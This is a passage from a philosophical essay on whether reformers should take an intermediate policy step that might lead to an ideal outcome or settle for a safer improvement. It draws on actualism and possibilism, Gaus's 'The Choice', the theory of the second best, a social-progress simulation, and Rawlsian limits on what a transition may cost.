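So far p has been something that reformers estimate but do not control. But suppose they will still be in charge at Q and could go on to R, yet would not, perhaps because they would have grown comfortable in office. Since going on would be up to them, it is not obvious that they may treat their future unwillingness as just another fact about their circumstances.

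Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The professor is invited to review a friend's book. In Baker's *Knowing Yourself*, the friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and the professor's review would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. The best outcome is that the professor accepts and writes the review. The professor is able to do this, but after accepting would keep putting the review off and never write it. No review at all is the worst outcome, so it would be better to decline and let someone else write one.

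*Actualists* think that the professor ought to decline. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an agent ought to do something if and only if they can do it and the result would be better than if they did anything else. *Possibilists* think that the professor ought to accept, because people ought to follow the best course of action open to them over their whole lives, and accepting is part of that course.

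Gilabert presents a political version in which Celeste, after a long time as party leader, considers resigning in favour of Delia, who has the same commitments but less talent. If both performed at their best, Celeste would do more for social justice. But she has good reason to fear that she is much more likely than Delia to become corrupt, and so would end up doing less. An actualist who accepted this prediction would tell her to resign, and a possibilist would tell her to stay and resist corruption. Gilabert is drawn to both answers. There is something morally troubling about Celeste regarding herself as a stone falling off a cliff when she could try hard to stay honest. But ignoring her known weaknesses would be a failure of self-knowledge, and other people would suffer for it.

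In the choice between Q and S, possibilists say that reformers who could go on from Q to R ought to adopt Q and then R, for a total of 4,400, and therefore ought to adopt Q. But if the reformers adopt Q and then stop, as everyone expects, the result is 2,000. Actualists therefore say they ought to choose S, which yields 3,000.

Possibilism looks bad here, and worse as the stakes rise, because it can require a step that will in fact lead to disaster. Possibilists reply that the reformers have an unconditional duty to adopt Q and go on to R, and also a conditional duty to choose S given that they will not go on. Advice raises a similar problem. If the professor asks a friend what to do, the friend should surely say "decline", which seems to show that declining is right. The philosopher Fred Feldman answers that good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what people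 say, and lives depend on the child turning right, one should tell the child to turn left.

These replies may save possibilism as a theory of duty, but a possibilist who makes them concedes most of what matters in deciding whether to support Q. A voter who expects a party to abandon R after winning office is in the same position as the professor's friend and should back S, and a possibilist can agree with this.

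The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape a duty by being the sort of people who would not fulfil it. Baker illustrates this with Sarah, who can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever. There is a spider on the lever, and if she tries to hold it down, she will eventually choose to flee out of fear, and everyone will die. If she sounds the alarm and runs, half the people will live. Baker stipulates that her fear does not take away her freedom, and argues that she cannot justify letting half her colleagues die by pointing out that she would otherwise have let all of them die. Similarly, a party cannot justify settling for S to the people who needed R by saying that it would have betrayed them at Q. The party may well have been right to prefer S to Q, but these people still have a complaint. Baker concludes that both theories have absurd consequences because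 the moral principles we ordinarily rely on are inconsistent.

Jackson and Pargetter try to preserve part of each side's view by making "ought" relative to a set of options. The reformers ought to adopt Q and go on to R when the options are all the complete courses of action, but they ought to choose S when the options are only Q and S, given what would follow each. They cannot do both, but they can still avoid doing anything wrong, because if they did adopt Q and go on to R, it would no longer be true that they would stop at Q, and the duty to choose S would disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that this gives the agent no guidance about which duty comes first.

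*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post that sides with actualism, argues that the choice of option set is merely a question about what people mean by "ought I to do this?". That seems true of much political argument. People who say that a party ought to adopt Q sometimes mean that Q is better than what the party would otherwise do, and sometimes that Q is part of the best thing it could do, so they can seem to contradict each other even when they agree on all the facts.

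The reformers should base their choice between Q and S on an honest prediction of their own conduct. If they are too optimistic, most of the harm falls on the people who would have benefited from S. Lawford-Smith, in *Non-Ideal Accessibility* (2013), treats the professor's duty to decline as a genuine obligation, and suggests that such duties might together form a practical morality for people who will not do all that morality ideally demands.

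Gilabert thinks that even if this prediction leads Celeste to resign, she should still regret not pursuing the better outcome. She should also work on her resolve and try to change the rules of her party and of the political system so that they discourage corruption. These last duties are dynamic because they make it more likely that she, or someone like her, could be trusted with the leadership later.

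Actualism is stricter here than its critics suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who can give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He *would* give it only if he read Singer, which he finds tedious. Actualists say that he must read, while possibilists have to say that he may play, since playing is also part of a best course of action he could carry out. Similarly, suppose reformers would go on to R only if they committed at the start to a public vote on it in year ten. Actualists would require that commitment, while possibilists would treat it as optional if the reformers could reach R just as well without it.

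Reformers will rarely be certain that they would stop at Q. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, argue that people's future free choices are never settled in advance, and that a person's duty now depends on the probability of their later choices. In their example, a doctor, Stella, can cure a patient with two injections, but the first does harm without the second, and there is only a 10% chance that she would give the second. A cure is worth +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the first injection alone would kill the patient, an outcome worth −10,000, then starting the treatment has an expected value of −8,999, and she should not start. But if the patient will otherwise die tomorrow, so that doing nothing is worth −9,999, she should take the risk.

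This is the same kind of calculation as the break-even one, but here p partly describes the conduct of the person doing the calculation. One can use it without accepting the claim about free will. It gives sensible answers in both of Stella's cases, but a version of the objection to actualism remains, because a party that lets its own commitment weaken until p falls below 0.42 gains permission to choose S. This is a reason to recognize a separate duty to keep p from falling, which a party can violate even if it then chooses correctly between Q and S.

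### When the next step belongs to successors

If today's reformers will be gone when the time comes to replace Q, actualists and possibilists disagree about much less. Possibilism concerns the best that an agent can do, and today's reformers cannot take a step that will fall to their successors. If the successors would refuse to take it, possibilists too can treat that refusal as part of the reformers' circumstances.

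The disagreement returns if a party or a state counts as a single agent that lasts for decades. The party *can* adopt Q and go on to R, since its next leaders could do it. A possibilist could then argue that the party ought to adopt Q even though its next leaders will refuse to continue. This seems a poor way to guide the present leaders, who may have no more control over their successors than over a rival party.

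An intermediate position, securitism, avoids the problem. Securitists count something as an option only if the agent can now secure it, roughly by forming intentions that would lead to its being done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason for the view is that people should treat their own future choices that they cannot now secure as they treat the choices of other agents. Critics object that securitism, like actualism, can excuse people because of their bad dispositions. But it has an advantage for institutions, since we do not have to decide whether a government in 30 years will be the "same agent" as today's. We can ask what people at P can secure, for example by writing the next step into law, and treat the rest as a matter of probability.

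A correct prediction that the successors will refuse to act does not excuse their refusal. Stemplowska proposes that agents are unwilling rather than unable to act if some conceivable incentive would get them to do so. A government that would move to R for a large enough payment is therefore unwilling, and people at Q can blame it for stopping there. But on this test, the incentive need not be one that anyone could actually offer, so the founders of Q cannot raise their estimate of p just because their successors could be persuaded. They need to know of an incentive that someone will be able to provide.

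### What opponents expect

The value of p also depends on people who do not want R. Suppose reformers propose public health insurance for children (Q), hoping that it will lead to public insurance for everyone (R). Private insurers might accept the proposal because it would remove the most sympathetic group from the debate and so make R less likely. Or they might fight it because a successful scheme for children would show voters that public insurance works.

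Q is easier to adopt if its opponents accept it, but their acceptance is also evidence that Q will not lead to R. Suppose reformers initially give Q an even chance of leading to R. They think well-informed insurers would accept Q with probability 0.8 if it was going to block R, and 0.3 if it was going to lead to R. If the insurers accept Q, the reformers should lower p from 0.5 to about 0.27, which is below the original break-even point. If the insurers resist, the reformers should raise p to about 0.78.

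Resistance is therefore encouraging in one way, but it may also defeat Q. Suppose that a failed campaign for Q leaves everyone at P, with a total of 1,500, because the chance to adopt S has passed. With p at 0.78, the campaign then needs about a 63% chance of success to be a better bet than S. Reformers can easily find that the version of Q they can pass will not lead to R.

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model a related problem in which the policy agreed today becomes tomorrow's status quo, and nobody is sure who will have the power to propose or veto changes later. They find that today's agenda-setter will settle for less than they could get now if the future proposer and veto holder are likely to be on the same side, whether for or against reform. Otherwise, the agenda-setter pursues short-run interests.

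Part of the reason for holding back is that people with a veto compare a new proposal with the status quo, so the less they like the status quo, the more change they will accept. A reformer who expects sympathetic successors may therefore prefer a modest reform now, because a generous one would make the veto holder content to stop there. For the same reason, an opponent of reform can concede a little now to make a larger change harder to pass later. Buisseret and Bernhardt also find that the best proposal can change abruptly as political conditions change, so a small shift in expectations about the next election could turn a good first step into a bad one.

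An agreement on Q may also rest on a disagreement about p. Reformers may vote for Q because they think it will lead to R, and opponents of R because they think it won't. Both sides may be sincere, and Q may pass easily, but one side must be wrong about whether R will follow. If the reformers publicly present Q as a step towards R, they may lose the opponents' votes. But if they deny it, they make it harder to ask for R later, and their own supporters may reasonably wonder why they gave up S.

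## Aiming at an ideal or improving step by step

The calculation in favour of Q needs a value for R and a probability of reaching it. Some philosophers think that reformers can seldom know either, and should concentrate on improving existing institutions. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued for this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) by comparing the pursuit of justice to climbing in a mountain range. Climbers can get higher without knowing where the highest peak is, and knowing it would not be enough to show them the way up. They need to find out what is blocking them and how to get round it. Similarly, people did not need a theory of perfect justice to see that abolishing slavery would make their society more just.

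In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons (2010) replied that climbers who hope to reach the highest peak do need to know where it is, because the easiest way up may lead away from it. They can end up on top of a foothill, where every further step goes down. S is like that foothill, and Q is like the valley they must cross to reach R.

Supporters of Q need to know less than Simmons's climbers, because R need not be the highest peak, only enough higher than S and reachable from Q. But to choose a route, they need at least a rough idea of R's institutions, not just the principles R should satisfy. Rawls's principles, for example, allow either a property-owning democracy or liberal socialism, and a step towards one may be a step away from the other.

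### Why Q can resemble R and still be bad

Choosing whichever available scheme looks most like R is unreliable, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. Suppose that an economy is fully efficient only if it meets several conditions, and that it cannot meet one of them. According to their theorem of the second best, meeting all the others is then generally not the best option, and meeting more of them can be worse than meeting fewer.

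For example, suppose a monopoly makes a product that costs $20 a unit and pollutes a river, doing $50 of damage per unit. Buyers value the product at up to $100, and this value falls by $1 with each unit sold. Efficiency requires both competition, which pushes the price down to the producers' costs, and a pollution tax of $50 a unit, which makes producers pay for the damage. The net benefit in the table is the product's value to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage.

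| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and a pollution tax | 30 | $450 |
| Monopoly and no tax | 40 | $400 |
| Monopoly and a pollution tax | 15 | $338 |
| Competition and no tax | 80 | −$800 |

The monopoly sells less to keep its price high, which happens to limit the pollution. Breaking it up without taxing pollution would make the market more like the ideal, but it would turn a benefit of $400 into a loss of $800. Taxing the monopoly would also make things slightly worse, so meeting neither condition is better than meeting only one.

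So Q isn't good just because it already has half the features of R. Resembling R might still make R easier to reach, but this needs a separate argument. If the government broke up the monopoly, the river might become so dirty that voters would demand a tax, or the many people who now bought the product cheaply might oppose a tax.

The theorem of the second best does not imply that resemblance to the ideal always misleads. Someone who understands why the ideal works can see that competition and the tax have to be introduced together here. It is harder to see which parts belong together when the ideal is a whole society.

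### "The Choice"

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed this difficulty into a general argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He argued that people who have an ideal of justice must often choose between making a fairly certain local improvement that leads away from the ideal and pursuing the ideal, which is much less certain. He called this "The Choice".

Replying to critics in *Cosmos and Taxis*, Gaus imagines a society that has to organise four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to markets, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 combinations. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else, and this arrangement scores 50 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, markets still handle private goods and democratic votes settle the other three.

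Suppose the society puts public goods to a vote. This brings it closer to the ideal, but the score might drop to 40 because markets still set incomes, and the rich might use their wealth to control the vote. If it lets officials set incomes instead, the score might rise to 60. But Gaus counts this as a move away from the ideal, because a new elite of experts would control much of the economy.

These scores happen to match the invented values for Q, S and R in the break-even example, where a continuation probability of about 0.42 was enough to justify Q. Gaus would object that nobody in this society could know that the ideal was worth 100. Social scientists mostly study economies in which markets supply private goods and set most incomes, so they have little basis for predicting how a society would work if it voted on incomes and jobs.

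Gaus derives The Choice from two assumptions. The first is that institutions interact. Gaus illustrates this with a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has N genes and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K others. When K is zero, every gene contributes separately, so a series of single improvements will lead to the best combination. As K rises, more combinations become local peaks, which no single change can improve. When K is at its maximum, changing one gene makes the organism's fitness unpredictable. If there are ten genes that can each be on or off, every combination has ten neighbours that differ from it by one gene, and a one in 11 chance of being better than all of them. About 93 of the 1,024 combinations are therefore local peaks, and only one of these is the best.

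Societies presumably fall between these extremes. Gaus cites fieldwork by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that changing one rule of an institution can lead to very different outcomes because its rules depend so much on each other.

The second assumption, which Gaus calls the Neighbourhood Constraint, is that people know much more about societies similar to their own than about very different ones. Without this constraint, The Choice would be much easier, because people could compare a temporary loss with a known gain.

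Gaus also expects people to revise their ideal as they approach it and learn more. They might even discover that they have already passed it. Circumstances can also change, for example if a new technology makes different institutions better at satisfying the same principles. People who accepted Q would then have made a sacrifice for an R that nobody wants any more.

This objection is serious when R is distant but weak when R is near. Celeste is waiting for a government that could take office after the next election, whose parties and policies voters already know. Marx's distribution by need would require an abundance and a public spirit that no large society has had, so nobody can say with much confidence how well it would work.

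The Choice can also depend on how one measures distance from the ideal. If we count how many of the four matters a society organises differently from the ideal, letting officials set incomes leaves the number at three, so this reform does not move the society further from the ideal. Gaus accepts that someone who classified societies differently might see the reform as a step towards the ideal and would not face The Choice. This is one reason Gaus wants people with different ideals to learn from each other.

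### Can reformers do both?

Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, agrees that people sometimes face The Choice but thinks they often only seem to. Reformers can try to get rid of an injustice while making the best of things for as long as it lasts.

In one of Räikkä's cases, a religious sect treats its children very badly. One organisation campaigns to make this treatment a crime. Another helps the children and persuades the sect to change some of its practices. This partial success becomes widely known, and public pressure for a ban falls. Räikkä thinks the two organisations should have coordinated their work.

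Coordination would help, for example if the second organisation used its publicity to explain how much abuse was continuing, but it might not be enough. If helping the children makes the public less willing to support a ban, however carefully everyone describes the situation, the organisations still have to decide how much help to give now. Räikkä sees a similar tension in improving refugee camps, since better conditions could weaken the pressure to stop keeping refugees in camps. Räikkä admits that designing policies that avoid such conflicts is demanding, and leaves open whether people can usually avoid The Choice when they pursue larger social ideals.

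Neufeld and Watson argue in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?* that followers of Rawls do not face The Choice in any serious form. They complain that nearly all of Gaus's historical examples are communist movements. Rawlsians in the United States would support reforms such as public funding of election campaigns, universal health care, guaranteed employment and limits on inheritance. Each reform would make the country more just now and seems to bring it closer to a property-owning democracy.

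Neufeld and Watson also think that an ideal can grow out of such reforms. Citizens who propose several reforms have to explain to others what society would look like if it adopted them, and check that the reforms do not undermine each other. If citizens propose enough reforms, they end up describing a whole society. Gaus replies that this check is not enough, because institutions that can exist together may still interact badly.

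Neufeld and Watson are right to ask for examples, and their list makes it plausible that many reforms are good both now and later. But Rawlsians could still have to choose between Q and S, because political opportunities are limited. Suppose a party expects to hold power for only one term and can pass only one large reform. Universal health care (S) would help millions immediately. Public funding of campaigns (Q) would help few people at first, but it would weaken the influence of money in politics and so might make all the other reforms possible, including health care (R). Both reforms lead towards the Rawlsian ideal, so this is not The Choice as Gaus describes it, but the party still has to decide whether to give up a large benefit now.

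### A simulation of the two strategies

Much of this disagreement is about how often people who improve things step by step get stuck, how far short they stop, and how much people who pursue an ideal lose on the way. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) point out in *Pursuing social progress* that philosophers have mostly been guessing at the answers. They built a computer simulation, since nobody can run history many times with different strategies.

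The simulation uses a grid of 33 × 33 squares, each representing a possible society. A square's horizontal position might stand for how widely people share political power, and its vertical position for how centrally they run the economy, so neighbouring squares represent similar societies. Every square also has a value. The program places between one and 19 peaks at random, makes one of them the highest (the ideal), and lets values change gradually between neighbouring squares. Agents start at random places and can move to any of the eight squares around them. They follow one of two main strategies:

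- **Ideal-seekers** know where the ideal is but can see the value only of neighbouring squares. They pick out the three neighbours closest to the ideal and move to the best of these, even if it is worse than where they are.
- **Step-by-step improvers** move to the best neighbouring square and stop when no neighbour is better than where they are.

Hankins and colleagues ran 500 trials for each of ten numbers of peaks, with 250 agents of each kind in every trial, for a total of 1.25 million journeys per strategy. They recorded how many agents reached the ideal, how good their final squares were, how often they stepped down to a worse square, and how much of the journey they spent below their starting value. Agents who wandered at random did worse than both other kinds on every measure.

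In a second experiment, they removed between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that nobody could bring about. The table gives the averages for both experiments, with final values as percentages of the ideal's value.

| | Ideal-seekers, no obstacles | Improvers, no obstacles | Ideal-seekers, obstacles | Improvers, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal | 100% | 35% | 67% | 31% |
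| Average final value | 100% | 73% | 79% | 70% |
| Average final value of those who fell short | none fell short | 58% | 37% | 56% |
| Steps that went down | 17% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Share of journey below starting value | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

Without obstacles, the ideal-seekers were bound to succeed. Even with a single peak, only about 54% of improvers reached it, because the grid has flat areas where no neighbouring square is better and improvers stop. With nine or more peaks, only about 29% reached the ideal, but the average final value was higher, at about 78% of the ideal's value compared with 59% for a single peak.

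If each step takes a generation, about one generation of ideal-seekers in six makes society worse, and about one in eight lives in a society worse than the original one. These figures don't measure how much worse, so the losses could be mild or disastrous. The average value along the whole path was nearly the same for both strategies. The advantage of ideal-seeking therefore comes mostly after society reaches the ideal, and depends on how long people can enjoy it.

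Obstacles did much more harm to the ideal-seekers. The ideal was reached by 98% of them when 6% of the squares were missing, 77% when 18% were missing, and 39% when about a third were missing. About 6% finished below their starting value, which can never happen to an improver. Hankins and colleagues examined a sample of 100 ideal-seekers more closely. Of these, 46 reached the ideal with few setbacks, 32 reached it after many, and 22 failed. In the journeys with many setbacks, about a third of the steps went down.

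With obstacles, the ideal-seekers still do better on average, 79% against 70%, so someone who cared only about the expected final value would choose their strategy. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcomes would be an improver. Hankins and colleagues say that their model cannot settle which of these gambles is better.

The ideal-seekers' trouble comes partly from how Hankins and colleagues defined the strategy. An ideal-seeker stops if all three squares closest to the ideal are missing, even if it could walk round the gap. Hankins and colleagues considered allowing such detours, but doubted that an agent who turned away from the ideal without knowing a route to it would still be aiming at it.

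For the same reason, the simulation does not test the case for Q. Its agents see only neighbouring squares, so they cannot know that a particular loss leads to something better and accept it for that reason. In Celeste's position, an improver would join the alliance because it offers the best policies available now. An ideal-seeker would probably join too, because a government that carries out some social reforms is more like the one Celeste wants than another term in opposition is. Neither would wait for the next election. The 67% success rate is therefore not an estimate of the continuation probability of a planned sequence such as Celeste's, and the ideal-seekers' failures do not show that planned detours usually fail.

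Hankins and colleagues deliberately left out planned routes. They think it fanciful that people could assess the drawbacks and benefits of whole paths to a distant ideal, and most squares have hundreds of millions of such paths. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can find the *best* path across a large grid. But supporters of Q often need to assess only one two-step path and compare it with S.

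In other ways, the simulation makes it easier to pursue an ideal. The ideal never moves, everyone knows where it is and agrees that it is best, and no opponents try to block the way. A long stay on a square also never makes it harder to leave, even for an agent that took a step down to reach it.

### Institutions as experiments

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, argues that reformers should give up ideal theory and, besides solving particular problems, favour changes that make society better at improving itself, whatever it later decides to aim for. Barrett thinks solving one problem at a time is not enough because the solutions may work badly together, or one may make a more important reform harder later. These interactions also make it too difficult to work out which institutions would be ideal and how to reach them.

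Such changes help people learn from experience and act on what they learn. Legislators might write laws that expire unless their successors renew them, or reduce the number of bodies that can veto a reform. They would be wary of constitutional clauses that nobody may amend, and of policies that create powerful groups with an interest in keeping those policies.

This suggests a different way of justifying Q. Suppose a government could introduce a decent national programme for the unemployed (S), or spend ten years trying five unfamiliar schemes in different regions (Q). On average the trials would serve people less well than S. But if each scheme has an independent one in five chance of proving much better than S, there is about a 67% chance that at least one will. If there is then a 70% chance that the government adopts a successful scheme, the chance of reaching something much better is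 about 47%, and this case for Q doesn't require anyone to know at the start which scheme will succeed.

The independence assumption matters because all five schemes might depend on the same mistaken idea about why people are out of work. If they do, they will probably all fail, and trying five is little better than trying one. So it is better to test schemes that differ in their basic assumptions. Gaus gives similar advice to a manufacturer, who should have most research teams make small improvements to the existing product, but might also let a few work on radical alternatives whose chances of success nobody can estimate.

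Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, defend social experiments as a way for people to find out which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them. They also identify four problems, all of which could affect the regional trials:

- **Information.** The trials may not reveal what the government needs to know. For example, people might behave differently under a scheme that they know will end in ten years.
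- **Selection bias.** The government may never try some of the most informative schemes, perhaps because they would embarrass it or threaten its supporters.
- **Uptake.** A later government may ignore the results or misuse them.
- **Risk.** A scheme may do serious harm to the people in its region, who may not have agreed to take part.

Uptake poses the same problem as getting from Q to R in any other sequence, because someone has to take the next step. Reformers who promise to learn from trials therefore still need to estimate the continuation probability. But they can be vaguer about R, because they need to believe only that the trials will probably turn up something better than S and that people will adopt it.

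Reformers also need some way to recognise success. People who disagree about whether a scheme for the unemployed should raise incomes or get people into work may draw opposite conclusions from the same results. So reformers need standards for comparing one society with another, even if they can do without a description of the ideal one. Sen thought that people could often make such comparisons without an ideal. The idea of "viatopia", an intermediate society with no fixed destination, extends this approach from particular reforms to the future of a whole civilisation.

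An experimental Q is usually safer than an ordinary one because people can abandon it if it goes badly, so a lower continuation probability is enough to justify it. But this also makes Q easier for opponents to abolish. If every regional scheme expires after four years unless the legislature renews it, a hostile majority can end the trials just by not renewing them, before anyone has learned anything from them. Reformers might therefore guarantee the trials for the full ten years, while letting an independent body stop any scheme that is doing serious harm.

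## Moral limits on an intermediate step

Suppose the government of a poor country can afford only one large health reform. It can open a clinic in every district within a year (S), or spend ten years building a national epidemic service with laboratories and trained inspectors (Q). The clinics would help more people now, but running them would use up the budget for decades. The epidemic service would train the staff and attract the foreign partners that the country needs to provide free health care for everyone and early warning of epidemics (R). Suppose also that, as in the break-even example, the period is 50 years, and each year is worth 40 under Q, 60 under S and 100 under R. If the continuation probability is 0.6, Q has an expected value of 3,440, against 3,000 for S.

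The government may still be wrong to build the service. That depends on what it would have to do to people along the way.

### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls held that steps towards justice must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, but he did not explain how to interpret these three conditions or how to weigh them against each other. Simmons tried to do so.

Hendrix (2010) explains in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* that Simmons requires a policy to be possible and effective as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, not just the one it addresses. This makes Q easier to defend, and Simmons accepts that a morally worse policy can be right for now if the alternatives would permanently block further progress. But Simmons also wants reformers to address more grievous injustices before less grievous ones. If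 sick people in remote districts suffer the worst injustice in the country, that is a reason to open the clinics first.

Moral permissibility is the hardest condition to interpret. Fuller (2011), in *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice*, takes three possible readings from Simmons:

- Officials do not have to do anything clearly immoral, or condone it, to carry out the policy.
- The policy does not create a more grievous injustice in order to remedy a less grievous one.
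- The policy does not impose excessive costs on individuals, such as people who have planned their lives around the old institutions.

Fuller adopts all three, which seems wise because each misses something. A rule against creating worse injustices would still allow officials to frame an innocent person to end a famine. A rule about what officials do would allow an honest government to ruin people by changing the law overnight.

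### A limit or a cost?

Suppose the epidemic service will work only if inspectors can lock people up for months without a hearing for refusing a blood test. The government could treat this as one more harm to weigh. If the detentions reduce the value of a year under Q from 40 to 30, the break-even probability rises from 0.42 to 0.54. The continuation probability is 0.6, so Q is still better, by 3,180 to 3,000. Or the government could treat the right to a hearing as a limit. It would then rule out this version of Q before calculating anything, and no improvement in R could change that.

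Gilabert leaves room for both approaches. He advises reformers to include moral costs when they calculate expected value, but also warns that "one step backward, two steps forward" is sometimes unacceptable. The strategy may sacrifice some people's rights to benefit others, or to benefit the same people later. Gilabert does not say when this is acceptable.

The choice of approach affects how hard reformers look for alternatives. If detention is only a harm to be weighed against the benefits, the government has little reason to spend two years designing a gentler service that would be only slightly better overall. If detention is morally ruled out, the government must find a gentler service or give up Q, and it might discover that paying people to take the test works just as well.

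A middle position is that rights are limits that may be crossed only to prevent a catastrophe. This fits many people's judgments about war and natural disasters, though nobody has a precise account of how bad the catastrophe has to be.

### Rights and the priority of liberty

Rawls would have approached the detentions through the priority of liberty. His principle of equal basic liberties, which include free speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest, comes before his principle about opportunities and incomes. In a reasonably favourable society, no gain in wealth can justify taking away a basic liberty.

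As Fuller explains, Rawls also used this ranking to guide transitions. An unjust society should secure the basic liberties first, and may restrict them only for the sake of liberty. For example, it may temporarily limit freedom of association if public order requires it and the aim is full justice. So the government could probably quarantine people during a deadly outbreak, but it could not detain healthy people for months to introduce free health care sooner.

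Simmons goes further and interprets Rawls as holding that such temporary restrictions "do not really count as injustices" if they have the right motive and aim. This is hard to accept, because someone whom inspectors lock up without a hearing has a complaint even if the minister sincerely wants a just society. Governments that suspend liberties also usually claim to have good aims.

Rawls made an exception for societies too poor to establish the basic liberties effectively, which may limit them where necessary to prepare the way for a free society. Even then, a limit on everyone's liberty must benefit everyone in the long run, and an unequal limit must benefit those left with less liberty. Rawls later wrote that almost no existing society is too poor to be well ordered, so this exception would rarely apply. He also allowed that meeting basic needs might come before the basic liberties, as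 far as people need this to understand and use those liberties. He thought the priority rules would probably fail altogether in the most "extreme and tangled" cases.

Fuller, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Colin Farrelly, doubts that the priority of liberty suits poor countries at all. Protecting liberties costs money, because it requires courts, police and people to supervise the police. A government could spend its whole budget on this and still not make liberties fully secure. The poorest citizens might reasonably prefer somewhat less secure liberties and more food.

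This is a good argument for letting a country spend less on courts and more on clinics, but a much weaker one for the detentions, because failing to protect everyone from arbitrary arrest is different from ordering arbitrary arrests.

Supporters of Q have a better answer. They can say that people's rights suffer whatever the government does. If everyone has a right to basic health care, S may leave many people without it for 50 years, so ten years of detentions could mean fewer violations in total. But people value the right to a hearing partly because it prevents officials from trading their freedom for someone else's benefit. If the government may detain them whenever this reduces the total number of violations, they lose that protection. The answer also requires that the service needs the detentions. If a judge could review each case within two days without much harm to the service, the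 government has no excuse for refusing these reviews.

### People who pay for R and never see it

Now suppose there are no detentions, but the government pays for the laboratories by closing the few clinics in the north, the poorest province. Many older people there will die before R exists. Britain placed a similar burden on the victims of an injustice when it abolished slavery but made freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices".

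Fuller argues that a transition should begin with the people who suffer most from several injustices at once. Fuller gives the example of a teenager from a minority group who leaves a farm that can't feed the whole family. In the city he finds only badly paid work and squats in a slum, where the police harass him. This makes him ill and costs him wages, so he eats less and gets sicker. Fully securing just one of his rights might do little good, because his other problems would undermine it. The government should instead tackle the particular dangers that make his group worse off than the next worst-off group, for instance by making his housing legal. Once his group is no worse off, the government should turn to the problems the two groups now share.

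Under this approach, the best-off benefit least and wait longest. Fuller contrasts it with a country that first secures the rights of the middle and upper classes, because that is easiest, and then slowly reaches the poor. That country's transition would be unjust even if the country eventually became just.

Helping the worst-off first could lead to a dead end, as S does. Fuller replies that nobody can be sure of this in advance, and that coming reasonably close to justice while putting the worst-off first may be better than achieving perfect justice at their expense. So Fuller would sometimes choose S even if Q were known to lead to R.

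Supporters of Q can reply that the worst-off include people who are not yet born, so putting the worst-off first may be a reason to choose Q. A child born in the north in 30 years may be as poor as anyone there today and, under S, will never have a proper hospital. This is probably the best reply, but it doesn't show that today's northerners should bear the burden. The government could tax wealthy citizens, as Fuller suggests, or build the laboratories more slowly and keep the northern clinics open. If slower building delayed R by two years, the break-even probability would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44.

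An unfair Q becomes harder to excuse the easier it is to spread the burden fairly. Compensation also has to come early, because a pension that starts when R does is no use to people who die before then.

### A say for those who live under Q

Suppose next that the government finds the money without closing any clinics, but sets up the epidemic service by decree. It dissolves the elected district health councils and lets a foreign foundation write the rules. The service is otherwise good, and most people will gain from it.

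Gilabert would object to this, because he thinks reformers should seek institutions and practices that share political power equally during the change itself. If R is meant to be democratic, people who decide together how to reach it have already begun to achieve it. Reformers should also try to argue with those who disagree with them, not merely predict or manage their behavior. Gilabert is right that people are more open to ambitious reform during a crisis, but a crisis is also when governments find it easiest to rule by decree.

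The foundation's role raises a problem Fuller discusses. Rawls wanted rich societies to help poor ones without being paternalistic, but in practice donors often dictate the terms. A government that needs the money may have to choose between progress and self-rule. Fuller thinks the government should renegotiate or refuse aid if the conditions would make life harder for the worst-off.

A supporter of the decree could reply that people cannot always have a say in the step that first gives them one. If landlords control the district councils and exclude their tenants, a vote in those councils would only confirm the exclusion. The workers in Gilabert's example, who campaigned for the vote, could not first hold a fair election on whether to grant it. This is a good reason to bypass an institution that excludes people, but it does not justify denying the public a say. The government could hold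 a referendum in which tenants can vote, or at least let them elect the new service's board.

If the demand is for everyone's consent, one landlord could veto the reform. If the demand is only for participation in a fair vote, a majority could vote to close the clinics in the north, even though the northerners had a say. So a reform can still be objectionable if it lacks either a vote or a fair distribution of burdens, even when it has the other.

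### Rotten compromises

In the last version, voters approve the epidemic service and its costs fall on those who can best afford them. But the service needs data from a neighbouring country, whose government runs brutal forced-labour camps. The neighbour will share the data only if the reformers send back 200 prisoners who escaped across the border.

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argued that people should often accept some injustice for the sake of peace, but should never make a rotten compromise. He defined this as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the bargain over slavery in the United States Constitution. He also condemned the Allies' agreement at Yalta to hand Soviet prisoners back to Stalin, though he defended their alliance with Stalin against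 Hitler.

Sending back the escapees would be rotten in this sense, because it would help keep the camps running. Simply exchanging information about diseases with the same government probably would not be. Meeting with people who run labour camps may be distasteful, but it does not by itself help them run the camps.

The reformers would themselves be handing over the 200 escapees, which weakens one argument for the deal. Someone might argue that refusal helps nobody in the camps and means more deaths at home, so the reformers would be keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. This would be a strong argument if the only thing wrong with the deal were whom it was made with.

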